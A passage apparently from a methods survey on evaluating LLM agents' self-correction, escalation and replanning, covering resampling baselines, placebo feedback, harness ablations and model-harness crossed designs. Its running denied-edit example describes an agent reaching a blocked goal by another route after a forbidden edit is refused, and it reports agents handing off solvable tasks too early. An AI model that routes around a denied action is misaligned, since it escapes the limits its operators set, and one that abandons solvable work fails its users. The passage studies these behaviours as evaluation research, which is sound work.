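A study that includes only impossible tasks can't show whether an agent also gives up on tasks it could complete. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues used an automated search to choose a harness for customer-service tasks, scoring candidates only on whether the agent stopped correctly when a task was blocked. On 32 new solvable tasks, the agent's success rate was 28.1% with the chosen harness and 59.4% with the harness the search started from. Each task was run only once per harness, but the drop is large. An experiment on stopping should include solvable tasks and temporary faults, and report early handoffs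 separately from failed repairs.

### A monitor that prompts the model to reconsider

Because Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the escalation tool, Chen, Zhao and colleagues tried a second intervention on new tasks. They added a harness monitor that looks for patterns in the tool results, such as a denied edit, a listing that shows the file belongs to the administrator, and a refused attempt to change its permissions. When it finds one, the harness adds a message that lists these observations and asks the model to consider what it can still do before deciding how to end. It also offers a ticket template with the errors and attempted fixes filled in. The model had the escalation tool both with and without the monitor.

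The model escalated in 16.3% of runs without the monitor and 42.5% with it, out of 510 runs in each condition. The pattern across blockers is good evidence that the monitor's messages caused the increase. When source files were write-protected, escalations rose from 4 to 79 out of 102 runs. When the sandbox was lost, the monitor sent no messages, and escalations went from 62 to 59. The experiment doesn't show how much the template contributed, because the model always received it with the reminder.

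The harness had collected the observations and sent a message prompting the model to reconsider. A reader who saw only the tool calls might credit the model with recognizing the barrier unprompted, since all the evidence was already in its context. In the coding scheme for logs, an escalation that directly follows such a message is marked P.

After each escalation, a script, not the model, removed the barrier and let the agent continue. With the monitor, the share of tasks that ended in a successful repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%, but a similar share of escalations led to a repair with and without it (51% and 47%). The monitor mainly made the model ask for help more often.

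## Compare second attempts with independent attempts

An agent that was free to stop, chose to continue and then succeeded may still have learned nothing from its failure. Each attempt samples randomly from the model, so a second attempt can succeed by chance where the first failed. To show that the model learned from a failure, an experimenter has to show that later attempts do better than fresh attempts, with the same budget, by an agent that knows nothing about the failure. The result of those fresh attempts is the resampling baseline.

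### What chance alone achieves

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, as in the earlier best-of-*n* example. An agent can reach this success rate without using any information from its failures.

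Restarts can produce a new plan in the same way. Suppose the model in the denied-edit example starts with the forbidden edit in 80% of fresh runs and with the launch option in the other 20%. If the harness restarts the agent after each failure, up to a total of five attempts, the agent will raise the time limit in 67% of cases. Someone who reads the attempts in order will see a few denied edits followed by the launch option, and may well conclude that the model worked out the answer from the denials.

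The formula also assumes that a checker, such as a set of tests, can detect a successful attempt. This checker is usually part of the harness, and it explains much of what early researchers called self-correction.

### Compare attempts at the same tasks

Tasks differ in difficulty, which distorts any simple comparison of first and second attempts. Take an agent that succeeds with probability 0.8 on half of its tasks and 0.1 on the other half, and whose attempts are all independent. With 1,000 tasks, the expected results are:

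| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Successful first attempts | 400 | 50 | 450 (45%) |
| Second attempts, after a failure | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Successful second attempts | 80 | 45 | 125 (22.7%) |

The success rate halves, although the agent hasn't changed. Hard tasks make up half of the first attempts but 82% of the second, because the agent has already solved most of the easy ones. Someone who compared 45% with 22.7% might conclude that failure confuses the agent. They could also miss real learning. If second attempts succeeded 30% of the time, the agent would be doing better than the 22.7% expected from independent attempts, but its success rate would still be lower than 45%.

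Using the average success rate in the formula doesn't solve the problem. With *p* = 0.45, the formula predicts success within five attempts on 95% of tasks, but this agent would succeed on only 70% with independent attempts. If it reached 80% by learning from its failures, it would therefore appear to do worse than it would with independent attempts.

The experimenter has to compare second attempts with independent attempts at the same tasks. When the first attempt at a task fails, the experimenter continues one copy of the agent with the failure in its context and starts another copy from scratch, so both copies face the same mix of easy and hard tasks. Single runs vary a lot, so each copy should run several times per task.

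Results can also vary between repetitions of a whole experiment. In *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026), a language model wrote search programs either by building on earlier results or independently. In one replication, building on earlier results did better in four repetitions and worse in four, so a single repetition could have supported either conclusion.

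### Four controls and how they mislead

Fresh attempts show whether continuing after a failure helps at all. Other controls help to identify which part of the failure made the difference.

| Control | What a comparison with it isolates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent restarts with an equal budget | The effect of everything the agent carries over from the failure | The two sides may differ in randomness, in leftover files or in what counts as budget |
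| "Try again", with no details | The effect of the details in the feedback | The message still reveals that the answer was wrong |
| False or shuffled feedback | The effect of the feedback being true | False feedback can do harm, or can contain useful information by accident |
| A scripted or random policy in the same harness | The effect of the model's choices | A random policy may be too weak, and a script may contain its programmer's solution |

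Experimenters will often have to build the restarts themselves. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found that six of the nine driven by a language model, including Codex CLI and OpenHands, refine a single attempt and never generate independent ones.

An equal budget can mean equal numbers of attempts, model calls, tokens or dollars, and the winner may depend on the choice. For costs, Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a measure from the formula above. If each attempt costs *c*, a budget *C* pays for *C*/*c* attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*) raised to the power *C*/*c*. The method with the lowest chance of failure is therefore the one with the highest value of

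−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*

For example, a single model call that succeeds 20% of the time and costs $0.10 scores 2.2. An agent run that succeeds 60% of the time and costs $0.50 scores 1.8. Five independent calls cost the same as one agent run, and at least one of them succeeds 67% of the time.

The two sides should also use the same temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. At temperature zero, a model tends to give the same reply when asked the same question again, which makes the baseline useless. The environment also needs a full reset before each restart. If an attempt does something that can't be undone, such as refunding a customer, the restarts have to run in a copy of the environment.

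A plain "try again" carries more information than it seems to. If a question has two possible answers, it gives the answer away.

Shuffled feedback keeps the form of the real feedback but scrambles its content. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a careful version for models that write test inputs to expose faults in programs. The real feedback lists which earlier inputs exposed which faults. The shuffled feedback has the same template, number of rounds and length of history, but assigns the inputs and fault labels at random. The analysis also compares the two with equal numbers of usable replies, since one kind of feedback might produce more replies that fail to run.

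Real feedback should beat "try again" as well as false feedback, because a false message can send an agent in the wrong direction. A false message can also help by accident. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Most of this tendency disappeared when the transcript showed a different call failing instead, which suggests that the models were largely copying text from their context. But the substitute call shared most of its wording with the original, so the models could still copy from it, and the control understated the effect of copying.

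A random policy's results show roughly how much the surrounding system achieves by itself. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised a prediction method as laboratory results came in. On the main measure, its revisions did no better than random ones. The estimated difference was −0.008 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.018), so a small benefit or harm remains possible. Repeated feedback also had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation made at the start.

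In a task with many steps, a random policy almost never succeeds, so beating it shows little. A script that tries the next tool on a list after every error is a tougher control, but whoever wrote the list already knew which tools were worth trying.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested whether language models can improve by criticising their own answers, as many researchers then believed. The test used 100 graph-colouring puzzles, in which the solver must colour points so that no two connected points share a colour.

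| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 16% |
| Up to 15 rounds of criticism by GPT-4 itself | 1% |
| Up to 15 rounds of feedback from a program that checks the colouring | Nearly 40% |
| 15 independent attempts, any of which may be correct | 40% |

The program's feedback seemed to help a great deal, but it made no significant difference whether the program listed every error, named one error or reported only that the colouring was wrong. Independent attempts did just as well with no feedback.

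GPT-4's own criticism failed because it never identified a correct colouring as correct, although GPT-4 produced one at some point in 40 of the 100 puzzles. If the checking program had stopped each run at the first correct colouring, GPT-4 would have solved about 40% of the puzzles even with its own, often false, criticism. So the improvement came from extra attempts and a reliable checker, which are both part of the harness. But with only 100 puzzles, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of a few percentage points. The rounds of feedback also used a temperature of 0, while the 15 independent attempts used a temperature of 1.

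These results also show how widely the puzzles vary in difficulty. If every puzzle had a 16% chance of success, 15 independent attempts would solve 93% of them. The measured figure was 40%, probably because GPT-4 had almost no chance on many of the puzzles.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that earlier reports of self-correction had relied on an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model's answer was right. Huang and colleagues allowed up to two rounds of correction, with and without the key, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

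| | First answer | Corrected, with answer key | Corrected, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The key prevents a model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Without it, the models did this more often than they fixed mistakes.

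Random guessing could account for 12 of the 14 points GPT-3.5 gained on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options. If a script took over after GPT-3.5's first answer and picked at random among the options not yet rejected, accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%.

Huang and colleagues also found a case where the correction prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them. In their replication, correction raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% without correction, and correction then lowered this to 75.1%. Anyone testing a re-prompt or a reflection step should therefore check that it adds nothing to the task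 description.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared self-repair with resampling. In self-repair, a model receives its failed program with an error message, explains the mistake and writes a new version. For GPT-4 on 300 programming problems, starting with varied programs mattered more than repeatedly repairing any one of them. Ten initial programs with one repair each gave a success rate 5% higher than the same total number of independent programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each gave a rate 3% lower.

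Better feedback did help. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the mistakes, the share of GPT-4's repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%, so its repairs had been limited partly by the quality of its own explanations.

Researchers often left resampling out when they tested complete agents. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared three agents with simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents add reflection (Reflexion), a search through alternative solutions (LATS) or a debugger (LDB). The "Retry" baseline prompts GPT-4 with the same question up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same with a gradually rising temperature.

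| Method, all with GPT-4 | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |

None of the agents was significantly better than warming. HumanEval was already too easy to leave much room for improvement, and Kapoor and colleagues note that reflection and debugging may help more on harder programming tasks. But the published gains of these agents were not enough to show that reflection or debugging had caused them.

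### How a failed attempt affects the next one

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the parts of self-repair more finely. Three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, attempted 378 short programming tasks. After a failure, each model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

| What the model receives after a failure | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
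|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The choice of baseline reverses the conclusion for the smallest model. It solved 56.6% of the tasks without retries, and retrying with test output raised that by 12.2 points, but the result was still 6.1 points below what it achieved with fresh attempts. For the largest model, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

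Adding the test output to the bare notice had no measurable effect at any size. The harm came from the failed program. With it in the context, the models wrote a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started from scratch. Verma calls this anchoring. Seeing the failure made the models more likely to retry or make a local repair, and less likely to replan.

To test whether any extra text distracts a small model, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks, which made no detectable difference. The penalty also appeared in a second family of models. It was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, which makes sense because being anchored to a good attempt does less harm. That is a reason not to expect the same penalty in much stronger models.

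*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled experiment on small code models, found that informative feedback and blind resampling solved equally many cases, but not the same ones. Feedback may therefore have helped on some tasks and, on others, anchored the models to their earlier attempts. Totals would hide this difference, so results should include how often each method succeeded on a task where the other failed.

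### Reasoning models and agents

Newer experiments have produced more mixed results than those of 2023. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often appear to check and revise their work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every point where such a model reached a possible answer and kept reasoning. Across eight models and five sets of maths problems, more than 90% of these reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

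This is good evidence that text that looks like self-correction usually isn't. It is weaker evidence about replanning, because the models got no signal that they had failed, and many of the answers they confirmed were correct. The count also excludes cases where a model changed its plan by abandoning an approach before it reached a first answer.

Training affects how models respond to a plain "try again". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model with reinforcement learning to answer maths questions in one turn. In about 70% of the cases where it then failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Models trained with "try again" messages had success rates up to 14% higher over five turns than models trained on single turns had with five independent answers. The new training also improved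 the models' first answers, so learning from failure explains only part of the gain.

Liu and colleagues also point out that, in theory, an agent that sees its past failures should never do worse than one that doesn't, because it could ignore them. Verma's small models did worse, so they must have been unable to ignore their past failures.

Some more capable models seem to benefit from the content of feedback. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repeated attempts at puzzles with different levels of feedback. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 68% with what the paper calls suggestive feedback. But with a chain-of-thought prompt, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini reached their best results when the harness only saved their progress and asked them to continue.

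*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports larger gains from error messages on coding tasks. Compared with a single attempt, up to four repairs improved the scores of seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 5 to 17 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 points on a second benchmark. Repair did at least as well as resampling for three of the four models compared, but the repairs ran at temperature 0 and the resampling at 0.8.

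For the repairs at temperature 0, however, most of the improvement probably did come from having the failed program and the error message in the context. Asking the same question again at that temperature changes little, and in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment it raised GPT-4's score by only 2.4 points. Arimbur's design can't show whether the program or the message mattered, because it has no condition with an uninformative message.

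Dong and Shigida compared independent answers with runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that can execute and debug its programs. They used 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and models including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, with limits of $2 and 50 model calls per problem. Independent answers solved more problems for the same money and the same number of calls. The agent still solved fewer when its budget was split among three fresh runs.

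The baseline had an advantage here, since a problem counted as solved if the contest's judge accepted any one of the independent answers. Contest problems are also self-contained, and Dong and Shigida limit their conclusion accordingly. When a task depends on files or a service that the model can only learn about by acting, an independent answer without tools isn't realistic, so the baseline should be a complete fresh run of the same agent.

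Newer agents can improve greatly over many attempts, and these gains need the same scrutiny. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), agents developed training data to improve a model's score on tests such as AIME 2026, a maths competition. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts, then reached 55% on the ninth. Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra never beat its first attempt. Claude Code might have learned from its eight failures, or it might have been lucky on the ninth attempt. Comparing its best attempt with its first can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing its results with several sets of nine independent attempts could.

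### Look for new plans as well as successes

The controls also apply to tests described as replanning. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on household tasks in two simulators and analyzed replanning. The models often left out a necessary step, such as standing up before walking to another room. Suppose a model gets three attempts at such a task and receives the simulator's error message after each failure. A higher success rate after three attempts than after one would not show that the model had used the messages. The experimenter would also need the success rates for three independent plans, for three attempts with only the message "that plan failed", and for three attempts with error messages taken from other plans.

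Even if success rates were higher with the real messages, the model might not have replanned. It might only have made a local repair, such as adding "stand up" to an otherwise unchanged list of steps. A model can also make a sensible new plan that fails. Success rates therefore can't replace labels for what the agent did, and those labels need their own baseline.

The baseline for replanning is how often a fresh attempt would have used a different plan. In the denied-edit example, fresh runs start with the launch option 20% of the time. If the agent turns to the launch option after 65% of denials, the denial raised the rate by 45 percentage points. If it does so after 20%, the denial made no difference, even though the log of each of those runs contains a failure followed by a new plan. A rate below 20% would suggest anchoring.

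Varying the error message then shows whether the agent uses the information in it. One group of runs could receive the true message, "edit denied, path outside the permitted folder", a second only "edit failed", and a third the false message "edit failed, disk full". If the agent switches to the launch option equally often in all three groups, it is probably responding only to the fact that something failed. If it checks the disk space after the third message and leaves the file alone after the first, its new plans depend on the content of the failure signal, which is part of the definition of a replan.

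## Remove harness modules and swap harnesses

An experimenter can also test whether a new plan came from the model or the harness by changing the harness. An ablation removes one component and holds the rest fixed. A swap moves the same model to a different harness, which changes many components at once. Researchers have run many experiments of both kinds, but nearly all of them measure how often the agent completes its task rather than how often it replans, so their methods are more useful here than their results.

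### What an ablation measures

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, define the marginal contribution of component *i* as

Δᵢ = Φ(H) − Φ(H₋ᵢ)

Here Φ(H) is the agent's performance under the full harness, on the experimenter's chosen measure. H₋ᵢ is the same harness with component *i* removed or replaced by something neutral. In the earlier example, the completion instruction's marginal contribution is the 20 percentage points it added to the replanning rate.

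The measured effect of removing a component depends on which other components are present. Suppose a harness re-prompts the model and also requests a new plan after every failure. The agent replans after 80% of denials with both components, 78% with either one alone, and 40% with neither. Removing one component lowers the rate by only 2 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 40. An experimenter who removed them one at a time would conclude that the model did nearly all of the replanning unaided.

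The experimenter can catch this kind of overlap by removing each component from the full harness and also adding each one to a minimal harness. With six components, this takes 14 conditions, including the full and minimal harnesses, while testing every combination would take 64.

### When one prompt does several jobs

Many agents have no separate components to remove. A single prompt may tell the model to plan, reflect after each step on whether the plan is working, and revise it if not. The model then does all three in the same stretch of text. Jung and Son point out that deleting one of these instructions also changes how the model carries out the others, so a change in performance can't be attributed to planning, reflection, or revision alone.

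In the denied-edit example, deleting the instruction to reflect might lead the model to write a first plan that starts with the launch option instead. The agent would then never encounter the denial, so it would replan less often, but not because it had stopped reflecting.

Jung and Son conclude that attribution works only if each component runs outside the shared prompt. This is right for claims about reflection in general, but too strict for claims about the prompt sentence. Running the agent with and without the sentence still measures the sentence's effect, as with a completion instruction, but the experimenter shouldn't call that effect "the contribution of reflection".

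### Battleship with planning written as code

To get components that they could remove cleanly, Jung and Son wrote them as ordinary code for a version of the game Battleship. The agent searches an 8×8 grid for hidden ships. It has 40 shots and can ask up to 15 questions, and its observations contain random errors. The harness has four layers:

- *Belief tracking* keeps 500 possible arrangements of the ships and fires at the likeliest square. It asks no questions.
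- *Planning* looks one step ahead at each possible shot or question and chooses between them by how much they would narrow down the possibilities.
- *Reflection* tracks how well the agent's predictions are doing. If confidence stays low, it switches to one of several prewritten adjustments.
- *Revision* uses the same trigger, but a small language model from the Gemma 4 family can write the adjustment.

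Each version of the harness played 54 games, three on each of 18 boards.

| Harness | Games won | Win rate | Turns with a model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 27 | 50.0% | 0% |
| With planning | 40 | 74.1% | 0% |
| With reflection installed but switched off | 31 | 57.4% | 0% |
| With reflection switched on | 30 | 55.6% | 0% |
| With revision by the model | 29 | 53.7% | 4.3% |

The planning code raised the win rate by 24 points without any model calls. The confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap slightly (37.1–62.9% and 61.1–83.9%), although Jung and Son state that they don't. If the games were independent, a difference this large would still arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The cause of the gain is less clear. The planning code asked about 12 questions per game while the belief-tracking code asked none, so the extra questions may explain the gain. Jung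 and Son reject that explanation, but they didn't test a version that asks questions at arbitrary times.

Switching reflection on made a difference of one game. Jung and Son argue that it helped on some boards and hurt on others, because a score for aiming accuracy rose by up to 0.140 on some and fell by up to 0.148 on others. With three games per board, chance alone could produce a spread like that. Their plot of the two groups also covers only 12 boards, recovered from lists of the highest and lowest results, so we should expect a gap in the middle.

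Merely installing the reflection layer reduced wins from 40 to 31. As Jung and Son acknowledge, installing it also changed the rules for asking questions, and the agent asked 8 per game instead of 12. A harness with a module switched off may therefore differ from one that never had the module.

The small language model wrote adjustments on 4.3% of turns and brought no net gain in wins. It had little left to add because code had already done the planning. This result doesn't show that language models contribute little to planning, since GPT-5 mini made every decision without any of this code and won 77.8% of games, about as many as the planning code. If an experimenter started with a capable model and added the planning code last, the code might seem to contribute little.

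The setting is also very narrow. In Battleship, a program can list the possible ship arrangements and calculate which move would reveal the most, but no program can list the possible reasons for a denied edit in this way. "Revision" here means adjusting the settings of a search procedure, which is a small part of what an agent does when it changes its plan.

### Planning, tools and context in coding agents

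Ablations of ordinary agents give less clear-cut results. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a coding harness that let them vary planning, tools and context management separately. Its planning component has an instruction to keep a plan, a reminder on the first turn, a tool for updating the plan, and a copy of the current plan in every query. This table gives the results for the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

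| Model | Solved without planning | Solved with planning | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the smallest model clearly solved more tasks with planning, and judging by the logs, it seems to have gained mostly persistence. Without the planning component, its median run lasted 5 turns, and 68.6% of runs ended before it had edited any file. With planning, the median was 40 turns, and 27.8% of runs ended without an edit. Planning shortened runs for the 550B model and Mistral, mainly by cutting repeated checks after an edit. A planning component can therefore lengthen one model's runs and shorten another's, and neither effect shows that a model changed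 its plan after a failure.

The harness still helped the models when planning was turned off. In every condition, a detector in the harness prompted the agent to change its approach after five identical calls in a row and ended the run after eight identical failing calls. An experimenter who wanted to measure replanning would have to remove this detector too.

Removing a component can create a new obstacle. In their tool ablation, Fan and colleagues removed all the file, search and web tools and left only the shell. The smallest model's success rate on the repair tasks fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, 66% of its runs ended after it had called tools that no longer existed. The 550B model did better with only the shell (69.4% against 65.8%). Mistral did much worse on the repair tasks (45.4% against 68.6%) and somewhat better on the command-line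 tasks (43.8% against 37.1%).

Context management mattered most when the context limit was small. Removing it lowered scores on the repair tasks by an average of 35.7 points with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but by 2.7 points with 128,000. Most of the loss came from runs that overflowed the context and ended. Comparing replanning in these short runs with replanning in full-length runs would be misleading, because many of the short runs ended before the agent could respond to a failure.

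### A real plan against shuffled words

Removing a plan also shortens the prompt, which could affect the agent. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) controlled for this in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Some agents received a human-written plan for the task, while others received the same number of words from the company's policy, in random order and in the same wrapper.

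Agents with the real plan succeeded 7.17 percentage points more often than agents with the shuffled words, over 265 matched pairs of runs with four models (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). The difference was 13 points on the more complex half of the tasks and 2 points on the simpler half. The shuffled words did no detectable harm compared with no added text, so the gain probably didn't come from nonsense confusing the control group. But nobody recorded what information the plans' author had. If the author worked from the correct solutions, the plans may have contained part of the answer.

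In another condition, the models wrote their own plans before starting. This raised Qwen Turbo's success by 17 points over the shuffled words. For the other three models in the main analysis, self-written plans worked no better than the prewritten plan and may have worked worse. The 7-point gain therefore measures the benefit of being given a good plan, and is little evidence of whether the models can write one, let alone revise it when a step fails.

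The same study tested a completion check. After each run, the model that had done the task reviewed its last few messages and could reject the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Because the run was already over, the model could not repair the results it rejected.

The check also couldn't affect whether the agent had succeeded, so it is a useful gauge of noise. Agents with the check succeeded in 40.2% of runs and agents with a bare harness in 37.9%. This 2.3-point difference must come from chance or from small differences in which runs were available. Agents with a component that let them evaluate and repair their work, at about twice the cost, succeeded in 36.2% of runs. That is 1.7 points below the bare harness, a smaller difference than the one the check produced, so it isn't evidence that the repair step either helped or harmed.

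### Crossing models with harnesses

An ablation with a single model can't show whether the result holds for other models. A crossed design runs every model under every harness on the same tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* crosses five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks, and adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's own harnesses for their own models, for 66 configurations in all. These are the scores of two models under two of the harnesses on the 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

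| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 54.8% |
| Average | 53.2% | 45.2% | 49.2% |

Claude leads GPT by 7.94 points under OpenHands and trails it by 30.16 under PI. The interaction is the difference between these two gaps, about 38 points.

With more models and harnesses, researchers calculate an interaction residual for each pairing. It is the pairing's score minus the score that the averages predict:

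Δₘₕ = vₘₕ − vₘ. − v.ₕ + v..

Here vₘₕ is the score of model *m* under harness *h*, and a dot stands for an average over all models or all harnesses. For Claude under OpenHands, the residual is 57.1 − 43.7 − 53.2 + 49.2, or about 9.5 points. In a two-by-two table, all four residuals are a quarter of the interaction in size and differ only in sign.

Each configuration ran each task once, so some of this could be chance. If the runs are independent, the standard error is about 12 points for the interaction and about 9 for the gap under OpenHands. The gap between the models therefore probably does depend on the harness, although picking the most striking pair from a large table tends to overstate the interaction. The evidence that their ranking really reverses is much weaker, because Claude's lead under OpenHands is only five tasks and could easily be luck.

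The best harness for a model also depends on the tasks. For four of the five models, it changed from one benchmark to another. Only Kimi K3 did best under the same harness, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks.

The result of a harness swap also depends on the outcome measure. In the study that introduced the H[M] notation, Zhang and colleagues calculated residuals for valid completion, which means that a run ends normally and produces something the evaluator can score, whether or not it is correct. On the office-work benchmark ClawMark, Kimi K2.7 had a residual of +8.5 points under Pi CLI, and 99% of its runs were valid, but its average score was only 12 out of 100, compared with 70 under OpenCode. Averages across benchmarks can also hide interactions. Kimi's residual under Codex CLI was close to zero overall, but it was −17.6 on software repair and +14.4 on a long-context benchmark.

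### The same models under three agent designs

Repeated runs make a crossed design more reliable. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with three planned attempts per question. One harness used the plain ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a plan, then carry it out under a fresh prompt.

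On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the ReAct loop and 84% with the structured harness of planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Excluding them may make the structured harness look better than it is if the fault was more common on difficult questions, so the true gap is uncertain. The interaction between model and harness was highly statistically significant whether those runs were excluded or counted as failures.

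Part of the gap may come from differences in tools. The ReAct harness had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. The comparison between the two structured harnesses avoids this problem because they had identical tools.

Time limits cause a similar problem. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), switching from Codex to the Terminus-2 harness lowered the accuracy of OpenAI models by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap. A slow harness leaves less time for another attempt, which can look like a lack of persistence in the model.

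Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. This prediction failed on the harder questions within the Claude family, where Opus had the largest gap and Sonnet the smallest. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covered ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks, found that stronger models varied much less across harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73) but not on another (+0.16). These results don't support assuming that the harness stops mattering as models improve.

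### Dividing up the variation

Some researchers summarise a crossed experiment by calculating how much of the variation in scores comes from the models and how much from the harnesses. *How good is your harness?*, also presented at ICML 2026, does this for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others.

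*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives an explicit formula. It divides the total variation, SS_T, into parts for the model, the harness (SS_H), their interaction (SS_MH) and repeated runs, and defines

harness share = (SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T

This counts the whole interaction toward the harness. In the table for Claude and GPT above, the model accounts for 22.5% of the variation, the harness for 11.5% and the interaction for 66%, so the harness share is 77.5%. But the interaction belongs just as much to the model, and a "model share" defined the same way would be 88.5%. Reporting the interaction separately is clearer. Each pairing also needs repeated runs, because with one score per pairing this calculation counts all the chance variation as interaction.

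The shares of variation attributed to models and harnesses also depend on which ones a study includes. With five models of similar strength, harnesses account for most of the variation, but with a mix of weak and strong models, the models do. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds a range across models 5.2 times as large as the range across harnesses. This seems to contradict the ICML result, but the paper's statistical model has one term for each model and one for each harness, with none for pairings. A harness that helped one model by 10 points and hurt another by 10 would count as having no effect.

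### Equal pass rates, different behaviour

Sometimes the harness hardly affects success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models under three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48–50% of tasks and MiniMax M2.5 passed 38–46%, so changing the harness shifted pass rates by only 0 to 8 points. By contrast, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues cite swings of up to nearly 48 points for a single model.

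The small differences are a reason not to assume that every swap matters, but the study couldn't rule out larger ones, since the interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, including shared debugging instructions, which removed one of the main differences between harnesses.

The failed runs differed much more than the pass rates did. Each cell of this table gives the number of runs out of 50, first for Qwen and then for MiniMax.

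| Harness | Reasoning failure | Wrong solution submitted | Ran out of time or hung | Reached the turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 20, 15 | 0, 0 | 5, 9 | 1, 8 |
| OpenCode | 15, 16 | 0, 0 | 9, 11 | 0, 0 |
| OpenHands | 3, 1 | 6, 8 | 9, 13 | 6, 6 |

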